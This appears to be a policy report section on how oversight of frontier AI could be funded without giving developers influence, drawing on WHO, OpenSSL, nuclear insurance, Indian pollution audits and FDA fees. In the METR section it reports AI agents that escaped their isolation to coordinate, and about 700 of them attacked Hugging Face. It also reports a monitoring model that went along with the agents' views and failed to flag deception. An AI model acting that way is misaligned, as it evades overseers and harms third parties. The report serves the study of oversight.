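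### Dues that shrank and gifts with conditions

For its first few decades, WHO got most of its money from compulsory dues. Each member state owes an "assessed contribution", based mainly on how rich it is. In the 1980s the members limited increases in these dues to inflation, and in the 1990s they ended those increases too. By then voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and others exceeded the dues, and by 2020–21 the dues covered only about 16 per cent of WHO's budget.

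Voluntary funding raised large sums for WHO, which it had failed to do for British gambling treatment before 2020. But donors usually specified how WHO should spend the money. Campaigns against particular diseases, such as polio, attracted a great deal, while general preparation for outbreaks struggled to raise money. Many of the gifts also lasted only a year or two, which made it hard to offer people permanent jobs.

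A shared AI testing body could end up in the same position. Suppose it had $100 million a year, with $16 million from dues and $84 million from gifts restricted to testing whether models could carry out cyberattacks. If a new model turned out to be surprisingly good at biology, the body would have at most $16 million to investigate, and most of that would already go to salaries and rent.

In 2022, after the coronavirus pandemic had made the weakness of voluntary funding obvious, WHO's members agreed to raise their dues in stages to cover half of its core budget, at its 2022–23 level, by about 2030. They approved a 20 per cent increase in 2023 and another in 2025. The companies that pay towards WHO's influenza preparations are a separate case, because the member states decide in advance what the companies' money is for.

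Between those two increases, in January 2025, President Trump gave notice that the United States, the largest payer, would withdraw from WHO. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States owed 22 per cent of the dues, roughly $130 million a year, and gave much more than that voluntarily. WHO said it had not received the American dues for 2024 or 2025. It cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and laid off staff.

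Compulsory dues are therefore only as reliable as the means of collecting them. WHO's main sanction against a member in arrears is to suspend its vote, which does not deter a country that is leaving. Companies are easier to collect from than superpowers, because a court can seize their assets and a regulator can bar them from its market. But an international AI body that billed governments instead of companies would have the same problem as WHO.

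When a large payer leaves, the other members also pay more. If a member that pays 22 per cent of the budget leaves and the budget stays the same, everyone else's bill rises by 28 per cent. In the earlier example, where four developers divided a bill by revenue, A paid half, so the others' bills would double if A left. A could use the threat of leaving to bargain for a lower share.

### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

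OpenSSL is a free software library that websites and devices use to encrypt what they send. In April 2014 researchers disclosed a flaw in it, called Heartbleed, that let attackers read fragments of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Roughly one in six of the web's secure servers was vulnerable at the time.

OpenSSL, the library that protected a large part of the world's online shopping, had one developer working on it full-time. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's money, wrote that it usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned more from consulting contracts, though under $1 million a year in total, and those customers were paying for features they wanted, not to have old code reviewed. In the week after the Heartbleed bug was disclosed, about 200 people donated a total of about $9,000, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10.

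Companies that depended on OpenSSL had far more money than that and far more to lose. Within weeks, thirteen of them, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to a new fund at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Part of the $3.9 million total paid for full-time OpenSSL developers and a review of the code.

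The sum was tiny for any of the thirteen companies, yet nobody had paid it before. Free-riding is part of the reason, since thousands of other companies used OpenSSL and each could assume that someone was looking after it. Ignorance probably mattered as much, because people who use a library that works have no reason to ask who maintains it. The economic models of giving assume that each party knows what the shared work is worth to it, but before April 2014 hardly anyone had thought about what OpenSSL was worth to them.

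Google also started its own version of OpenSSL, called BoringSSL, and adapted it to its own products. A large company that loses confidence in a shared good can often afford a private substitute, and then has less reason to support the shared one. Similarly, a frontier developer with a good internal testing team may see less reason to support a common testing centre.

The money helped OpenSSL, but similar problems appeared in other projects. In December 2021 researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool written by volunteers that companies had built into an enormous number of products. The software industry met at the White House and drew up a two-year plan costing about $150 million, and a few large companies pledged an initial $30 million towards it. In 2024 an engineer discovered by luck that someone had spent years winning the trust of the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils,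 a compression tool, to plant a back door in it.

AI developers now donate to open-source software too. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in security grants from a group that included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic had earlier promised $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation, which looks after the programming language that most AI researchers use. These are generous sums for a field in which $2,000 was once a normal amount to receive in a year. None of the developers is obliged to give again, though they have their own reasons to, because their products run on this software and AI tools now send its maintainers large numbers of bug reports.

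### Nuclear power, where the companies kept paying

The best case for leaving the funding to industry comes from American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident nearly bankrupted the plant's owner and turned much of the public against every other nuclear company. By the end of the year the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and spread good practice. Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it. Around 2010 it had about 400 staff, and its members paid for its budget of roughly $100 million a year.

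INPO sends a team, including engineers borrowed from other companies, to each plant about every two years and grades the plant from 1 to 5. It keeps the grades confidential, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare at their annual meeting. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's standard history of INPO, takes its title from a remark often heard in the industry. Each company knew that another accident anywhere could close its own plants.

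Utilities faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment in front of their peers. They own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants and the cost of long shutdowns, so they all pay when one of them has an accident. NEIL insures only members of INPO and takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, requires every plant to carry about $1 billion of property insurance. A utility could lawfully resign from INPO, but it would then have to find that insurance elsewhere, and there are few alternatives.

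The regulator's power to close plants also helped INPO more directly, by making a company act on INPO's criticism. During the 1980s INPO repeatedly and correctly told the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania that the plant was badly run, but little changed. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a harshly critical letter to the company's board, and the company's top two executives soon left.

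INPO doesn't catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the NRC had missed it.

Even in the nuclear industry, compulsory payments cover much of the cost of oversight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges by the hour for inspections and licence reviews, and divides most of its remaining costs for power reactors equally among them, at about $5 million each per year. This resembles charging AI developers for each model tested and dividing the testing centre's fixed costs by a rule. If an accident at any plant does more damage than that plant's liability insurance covers, federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. Friedman's proposal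 for shared liability among AI developers would work similarly.

Frontier AI has some of the features that made INPO possible. There are few companies, they know each other, and an accident at one would hurt them all. But in 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies that couldn't take each other's customers, and state regulators usually let them pass their costs on in electricity prices. A utility lost nothing by helping another run its reactors better. INPO's success is therefore less relevant to AI companies, but it still has some relevance because INPO survived when many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s.

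### A mutual insurer for AI

Nobody has yet had to insure a frontier developer against a catastrophe on the scale that worries governments. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, covering a few major developers could reduce the risk of such a catastrophe and would have a reason to fund safety research.

Safety research has high upfront costs, and much of its benefit goes to competitors, so each developer does too little of it. An insurer that covers all of them doesn't have this problem, because it pays the claims whichever developer has the accident.

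Suppose the four developers' expected claims are $40 million a year for A, $30 million for B, $20 million for C and $10 million for D. A research programme costing $45 million a year would halve each developer's claims. A would save the most, but only $20 million, so no developer would fund the programme alone. A mutual that insured all four could fund it and save $50 million in claims, which would cut its total costs from $100 million to $95 million. If it charged premiums in proportion to risk, all four would pay 5 per cent less than before.

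Premiums of this kind would also fall if every member became more cautious, because the mutual's costs would fall, whereas shares of a fixed bill would still add up to the same total.

But D's premium would be $9.5 million, and its expected losses after the research would be only $5 million. If the mutual published its results, D could leave, bear its own risk and use the research for free. Then C would have to pay more and might leave too. Trout doesn't expect a suitable mutual to form by default and wants a law that requires developers to carry insurance for catastrophic risks. The law would also ban "pure captives", insurers that belong to a single company and cover only that company. A developer with a captive would be insuring itself, and the captive would gain nothing from making rivals safer.

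The proposal therefore still relies on compulsion, because the law would make developers buy the insurance, and the research budget would come out of the premiums. Its attraction is that the people choosing the research would lose money if they chose badly, unlike those in a government department or a charity.

Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that didn't fund the research, takes this problem seriously. Insurers can respond by monitoring their customers, charging riskier ones more or refusing to cover them. The net effect depends on whether these efforts outweigh the carelessness. Trout expects the best results for catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers. Customers can already punish a company for a faulty product, so insurance makes less difference when they are the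 ones harmed.

Sceptics can also point to cases, cited by Trout, in which insurers underpriced risks to win business or encouraged their customers to tick boxes and hide information. A single mutual wouldn't need to underprice to win customers, but the companies it was supposed to monitor would own it, and they might all prefer it to be lenient.

The limit on each policy also weakens the argument. If the mutual covered each developer for up to $10 billion, it would lose the same amount in an accident that did $10 billion of damage as in one that did $500 billion. It would therefore have a strong reason to fund research that prevents accidents altogether, but no financial reason to fund research that only makes the very worst ones smaller. An AI insurer would also find it harder to set premiums than NEIL, which can draw on decades of reactor operation. It would be guessing at first, and large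 developers would dispute its guesses.

### Who kept paying, and why

| Field | Main voluntary payers | Who paid little or nothing | Cost of not paying | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British gambling | The four largest operators | Most smaller operators | None above a token sum | A levy on licensed operators from April 2025 |
| US accounting standards | Accounting firms, companies and the financial industry | Many investors and companies that used the standards | None | A compulsory fee under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 |
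| WHO | Governments and foundations, mostly for chosen projects | Members that paid only their dues | None for gifts; loss of a vote for unpaid dues | Agreement in 2022 to raise dues, then the US withdrawal |
| OpenSSL | Almost nobody before 2014, then thirteen technology companies | Nearly everyone who used it | None | New funds after each crisis, still voluntary |
| US nuclear power | Every nuclear utility, through INPO | Nobody | Loss of insurance from NEIL | Still funded by the industry |

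Nuclear power is the only one of the five fields in which every company paid for decades, and the only one in which leaving was expensive. Fear of another accident led the utilities to set up INPO, but the history of open-source security suggests that such fear fades. The requirement to carry insurance remained after the public had stopped thinking about Three Mile Island.

The threat of new rules can also keep companies donating for a time. The big gambling operators raised their donations sharply when a levy was possible, and the industry cut its donations once the levy was certain. To make voluntary funding last, a government would have to keep threatening a levy without introducing one, and companies would eventually notice that the levy never came.

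The gambling charity GambleAware depended on four companies for much of its income, and WHO depended on one country. These large payers kept both organizations funded but left them vulnerable if one withdrew. A voluntary AI fund would probably depend on three or four developers, any of which could run short of money or fall out with the others.

Like INPO, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has few members, but so far it lacks the outside requirements that held INPO together. No insurer requires developers to join, and no regulator requires them to carry insurance, so Meta can stay out without any obvious penalty.

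These histories are not a fair sample of voluntary funding, though. Two of the five ended in legislation, which leaves a record of consultations, hearings and newspaper articles, while arrangements that work quietly leave much less. American car insurers have funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety since 1959 without being legally required to, and its crash tests influence car design worldwide. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues the certificates websites need for encryption, has run on sponsorship and donations since 2015 and serves hundreds of millions of sites. There must be many smaller examples that nobody has written about.

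Voluntary funding can also fail in ways that are hard to detect. Until the Heartbleed bug was disclosed in April 2014, OpenSSL would have looked like an excellent example of voluntary funding, because almost everybody used it, it cost next to nothing, and nobody was complaining.

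## Does paying for oversight give developers influence over it?

A developer that pays for oversight can influence it in three ways. It can threaten to stop paying, choose an evaluator it expects to be lenient, or control the evaluator's access to information and tools. All three remain possible if each developer sets its own contribution. A fixed share removes the threat to stop paying, at least for a single company. It prevents developers from choosing their evaluators only if someone other than the developers spends the money, and it does not change developers' control over access.

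A developer can influence an evaluator it funds without making an explicit threat. Suppose an evaluator has 40 staff and an income of $10 million, $4 million of it from developer A. If A stopped contributing, the evaluator might have to dismiss 16 people, and its director will know this when deciding how to word a report on A's newest model.

One possible safeguard is a **pooled fund**, which collects money from several developers and itself chooses and pays the evaluators.

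| Arrangement | Can a developer stop paying? | Can it choose its evaluator? | Can it limit access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hires an evaluator voluntarily | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It gives what it likes to a pooled fund | Yes | No | Yes |
| The law requires an audit, and it hires the auditor | It can drop one auditor for another | Yes | Only as far as the law allows |
| It pays a fixed share to a pooled fund or a regulator | Not lawfully | No | Yes, unless the law guarantees access |

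### Factories that hired their own auditors

Economists ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when a company can no longer choose its auditor. Highly polluting factories there must commission a yearly audit of their emissions and send it to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any auditor that filed false reports.

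But the plants chose and paid the auditors. The plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

Duflo and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two nearly equal groups for the 2009 and 2010 audits. Control plants kept hiring their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

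Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some control plants, which were still under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that only 41 per cent were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors at control plants wrongly reported 29 per cent of readings as legal.

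The reforms cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Audit firms that worked for both groups at once reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest auditors.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. Honest reports on AI models would probably also change developers' behaviour mainly where a bad result had consequences.

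### Which of the changes mattered?

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. But reported pollution in the reformed group fell during the first year, then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. This increase suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, though something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors also seemed to report more accurately at control plants once they learned that someone might repeat their readings there.

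Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If auditors had received a higher fee without checks, they could have pocketed it or passed some of it back to the plant. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors known for leniency would have won business even with occasional checks. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements would still have had a reason to make them up.

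The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the plants in the reformed group didn't pay for their audits. The trial is therefore good evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from the company, but it didn't test a pool funded by industry. A single plant paying into such a pool would have had little influence over a randomly assigned auditor, but the plants together might have lobbied for a smaller pool or fewer checks.

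Gujarat later adopted much of the package. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the state regulator now requires random assignment and repeat checks. The regulator also followed the advice to pay auditors a predetermined fee, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

AI regulators would find the repeat checks easier to copy than the random assignment. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year of the Gujarat trial, but only a few organisations can test the newest AI models well, and random assignment might send biology experts to test a model's hacking skills. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to get to know a client. Repeat checks could be fairly cheap. If a fund paid for 20 tests at $2 million each and had a second team repeat four of them, its costs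 would rise from $40 million to $48 million.

A bonus for accuracy would be riskier. Competent teams measuring sulphur dioxide should get similar numbers, but competent teams trying to make a model misbehave may find different problems. If evaluators earned more when their results matched, they might all run the same familiar tests.

Frontier developers and their evaluators are better known than textile factories and their auditors, so they have more reputation to lose. That helps, but famous firms can have the same conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

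### The donation Enron considered

In 2001 the body that oversees international accounting standards asked Enron for $500,000 over five years. David Duncan, the Arthur Andersen partner in charge of Enron's audit, emailed colleagues about the request. He wrote that Enron's chief accounting officer was inclined to give but wanted to know whether the money would bring any formal or informal access to the standard-setting process, such as meetings with the trustees.

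Enron never made the donation, and the email became public after the company collapsed. The email shows what a large donor thought it might be buying, but not that anyone sold influence over an accounting rule. The trustees who raised the money didn't write the standards, a separation meant to prevent such sales.

A voluntary contribution raises the question of influence because the donor has to justify it, usually every year. An executive who proposes giving $5 million to a testing body can expect the finance department to ask what the company will get in return. If the fee is compulsory, like the one that now funds American accounting standards, the executive only has to say that the law requires it.

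### Drug companies and the deadlines they paid for

Compulsory payment can still give an industry influence if the industry negotiates the terms. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review applications to sell new drugs. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million. A company owes it whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and the FDA decides which of its staff will do the review. Acting alone, a company cannot punish the agency for a rejection or choose a more lenient reviewer.

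The law that lets the FDA charge drug companies fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates performance targets with the industry. The best-known targets are deadlines, such as deciding on 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months. The fees pay for most of the agency's drug-review work, so if Congress let the law lapse, the agency would have to dismiss a lot of reviewers. The industry can't withhold money over a single decision, but it does have a say in what the FDA agrees to do in return for the fees.

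The companies were paying for faster reviews, and for the first ten years the law also barred the FDA from spending their fees on safety monitoring of drugs already on sale. That monitoring might have led to a drug being withdrawn.

Reviews became much faster, but researchers disagree about whether safety suffered. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were about five times as high for those approved just before the deadline. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the corrected figures showed no significant link. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved close to their deadlines. The economist Mary Olson found in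 2008 that faster reviews were associated with more reports of serious side effects.

Other studies are more favourable. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt and colleagues, 2005) found no significant change in the rate of safety withdrawals after the fees began. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to new drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even on extreme assumptions, it put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at about 56,000 years.

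These findings are compatible. Deadlines may cause some rushed decisions and still do more good than harm, because patients die waiting for useful drugs. The deadlines would probably put the same pressure on reviewers if taxpayers funded the whole agency, but the industry gets to negotiate them because it helps fund the agency.

Delaying the release of an AI model also has downsides, though it's harder to argue that 30 more days of testing would lead to many deaths. If developers paid for the tests in Hassabis's 30-day window before release, they could reasonably want a promise that testing would finish on time. But a team that found something alarming on day 28 would then have only two days to investigate. A legislature could set the deadline itself and let the evaluators extend it for a stated reason. It could also make the charge permanent, so that the overseer wouldn't have to win the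 industry's support every five years.

American drug law has another safeguard worth copying. The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps providing a minimum amount of tax money, which makes it harder for lawmakers to leave the agency entirely dependent on the companies.

### Credits from the company under investigation

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, doesn't take payment from developers for independent assessments. Its investigation of OpenAI in summer 2026 shows how much influence a developer can have without paying.

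In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the agents had done and why.

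METR accepted about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models and used them in six days. It needed them to analyse around 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. The sum is nearly 4 per cent of what the American government's testing centre receives in a year.

The credits were for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models under investigation. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were running on it. METR found that it often accepted the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR didn't catch the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. With cash instead of credits, METR might have paid for a second analysis by a rival company's model, though OpenAI could have refused to let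 a rival process its records.

OpenAI also had a lot of control over what METR could investigate. It chose the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked to add. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. METR couldn't run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had restricted access to that model after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR had recently argued that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

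OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

METR says in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies. It worried that its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to look into future incidents, and it says this concern affected its judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. This is unusually direct evidence that an evaluator can feel pressure to be tactful even when it takes no fee, because it still needs the developer to give it access again. Outsiders can't tell how different the report would have been without that pressure.

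The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticises OpenAI for dictating the terms of the investigation and limiting it to one week of a two-month episode. OpenAI's own report covered the whole period, but in less depth.

In OpenAI's favour, it invited METR back twice after METR pointed out gaps in the data. It made nine researchers available to answer questions and raised METR's usage limit for GPT-5.6 Sol from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also turned off filters that had been blocking analysis of the cyberattack, which METR called crucial. As far as METR's account shows, OpenAI did all this voluntarily, so another developer could refuse after a similar incident.

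### Why evaluators want the industry's money anyway

Refusing everything developers offer would make evaluators more independent but less capable. METR, for example, uses a large amount of free computing in its normal work. METR (2026) reported that an intruder used credentials stolen from METR to consume about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had provided for free. The theft went unnoticed for weeks, partly because METR's own evaluations already used so much computing.

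Good staff are expensive too. If a testing body with 50 researchers had to pay each of them $500,000 a year instead of $200,000 to compete with developers, its annual costs would rise by $15 million, more than the current budget of the American government's centre. Legislators may be unwilling to fund such salaries, which developers already pay.

Government funding can also bring political pressure. A government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed might not welcome a report that one of their models is dangerous, and it can cut the testing body's budget. A testing body funded by both industry and the state would be less vulnerable to pressure from either, provided neither could shut it down alone.

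Replacing industry money would still leave some financial ties. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that evaluators who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it or hope to return. A researcher with $2 million of stock in a developer has a large personal stake in the result, whoever pays their salary. An evaluation organization could require staff to sell such shares or stay out of tests of that company, though employees of private companies often can't sell when they want to.

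Computing credits are easier to replace than anything else developers provide. A fund could have bought METR's $400,000 of credits at the normal price and let METR choose the model. But unreleased models and internal company records have no normal price, so an evaluator that needs them still depends on the developer or on a law that makes the developer hand them over.

### California lets developers pay their verifiers

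California has chosen to regulate the relationship between developers and evaluators without separating them financially. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a category of approved AI auditors called independent verification organisations. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, but the responsible state agency has until the start of 2028 to write the detailed criteria.

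The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a verifier accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates". Neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The verifier must also manage conflicts of interest, stay free of the company's control, and report each year any funding changes that affect its independence. The agency will write procedures for suspending verifiers that break the rules. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with its own independence standards, according to CIO Dive.

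SB 813's rules should stop the crudest abuses, such as a bonus for a clean report. But a verifier that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please its client, even if the fee for this year's report is fixed. Similar rules in Gujarat didn't stop auditors from filing false reports. The Gujarat trial also makes "reasonable market rates" look like a weak standard, because the market rate there was well below the cost of doing the work properly.

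The Californian law doesn't require developers to hire a verifier. The main legal benefit of hiring one is that, if someone sues over harm caused by the model, a court may treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives developers some reason to want a verifier that a judge would respect, but also a reason to prefer one that doesn't put embarrassing findings in writing.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a stronger incentive, protecting developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models if they choose to submit to a private certifier. The government would authorise and supervise several certifiers, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball argues that conventional regulators would adapt too slowly, and that nobody yet knows which approach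 to governing frontier AI is best.

Competition could produce better tests, but it would also let a developer switch certifiers after a bad report. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but passing would be so valuable that developers would still have a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier the government tolerated. The government could instead let certifiers compete for approval and then assign them to developers itself. A lenient certifier would then lose business to a cheaper or better one only if the government also compared their work.

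### What a pooled fund could fix

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund to take the choice of evaluator away from developers. They suggest that the leading companies contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which covers long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. In July 2025, they estimated the leading companies' capital spending at $19–100 billion, so each would contribute about $10–50 million. They compared this with what large American companies pay for financial audits.

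Spending has grown a lot since then. Early in 2026 Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. If all of it counted, Amazon would owe about $100 million, Alphabet $90 million and Meta $63 million. Together they would provide roughly $250 million, two and a half times what Representative Obernolte thought the American testing centre needed. The actual total would be lower, because Amazon also builds warehouses and not every data centre is for AI.

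Capital spending is also an awkward base because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from other companies, whose capital spending pays for the chips. Read literally, the formula would charge the chips' owners most of the bill and these two leading developers much less. The fund could count rental payments as well, but it would then have to avoid charging for the same chips twice.

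An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would set minimum qualifications for evaluators, approve their methods, and rotate those that had worked with the same developer for a set period. It would also give evaluators a protected way to report interference and penalise companies that retaliated. Most of these measures address weaknesses that the Gujarat trial exposed, though the proposal doesn't include random assignment or repeat checks.

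The proposed contributions would follow a formula but remain voluntary, so a large developer could still threaten to leave. If three companies gave $100 million, $90 million and $63 million, losing the largest would cost the fund about 40 per cent of its income. A reserve worth a year's spending and a two-year notice period for members would weaken the threat, though a compulsory charge would be safer still. The founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could write the reserve and notice period into its charter.

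Pooling can also make evaluators dependent on one fund. If that fund paid for most frontier testing, an evaluator that annoyed its managers might be unable to find other work. Developers with seats on the fund's board could then influence every evaluator at once, which would be worse than each developer hiring its own. Developers should therefore have no vote on which evaluators the fund hires or what those evaluators publish. It would also help if governments and philanthropists kept paying for some tests separately.

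A legislature can force a developer to give evaluators access, which a private fund can't do however well it is governed. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and fine a company that refuses. But these powers mainly concern models on the European market, and the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI said it didn't intend to release.
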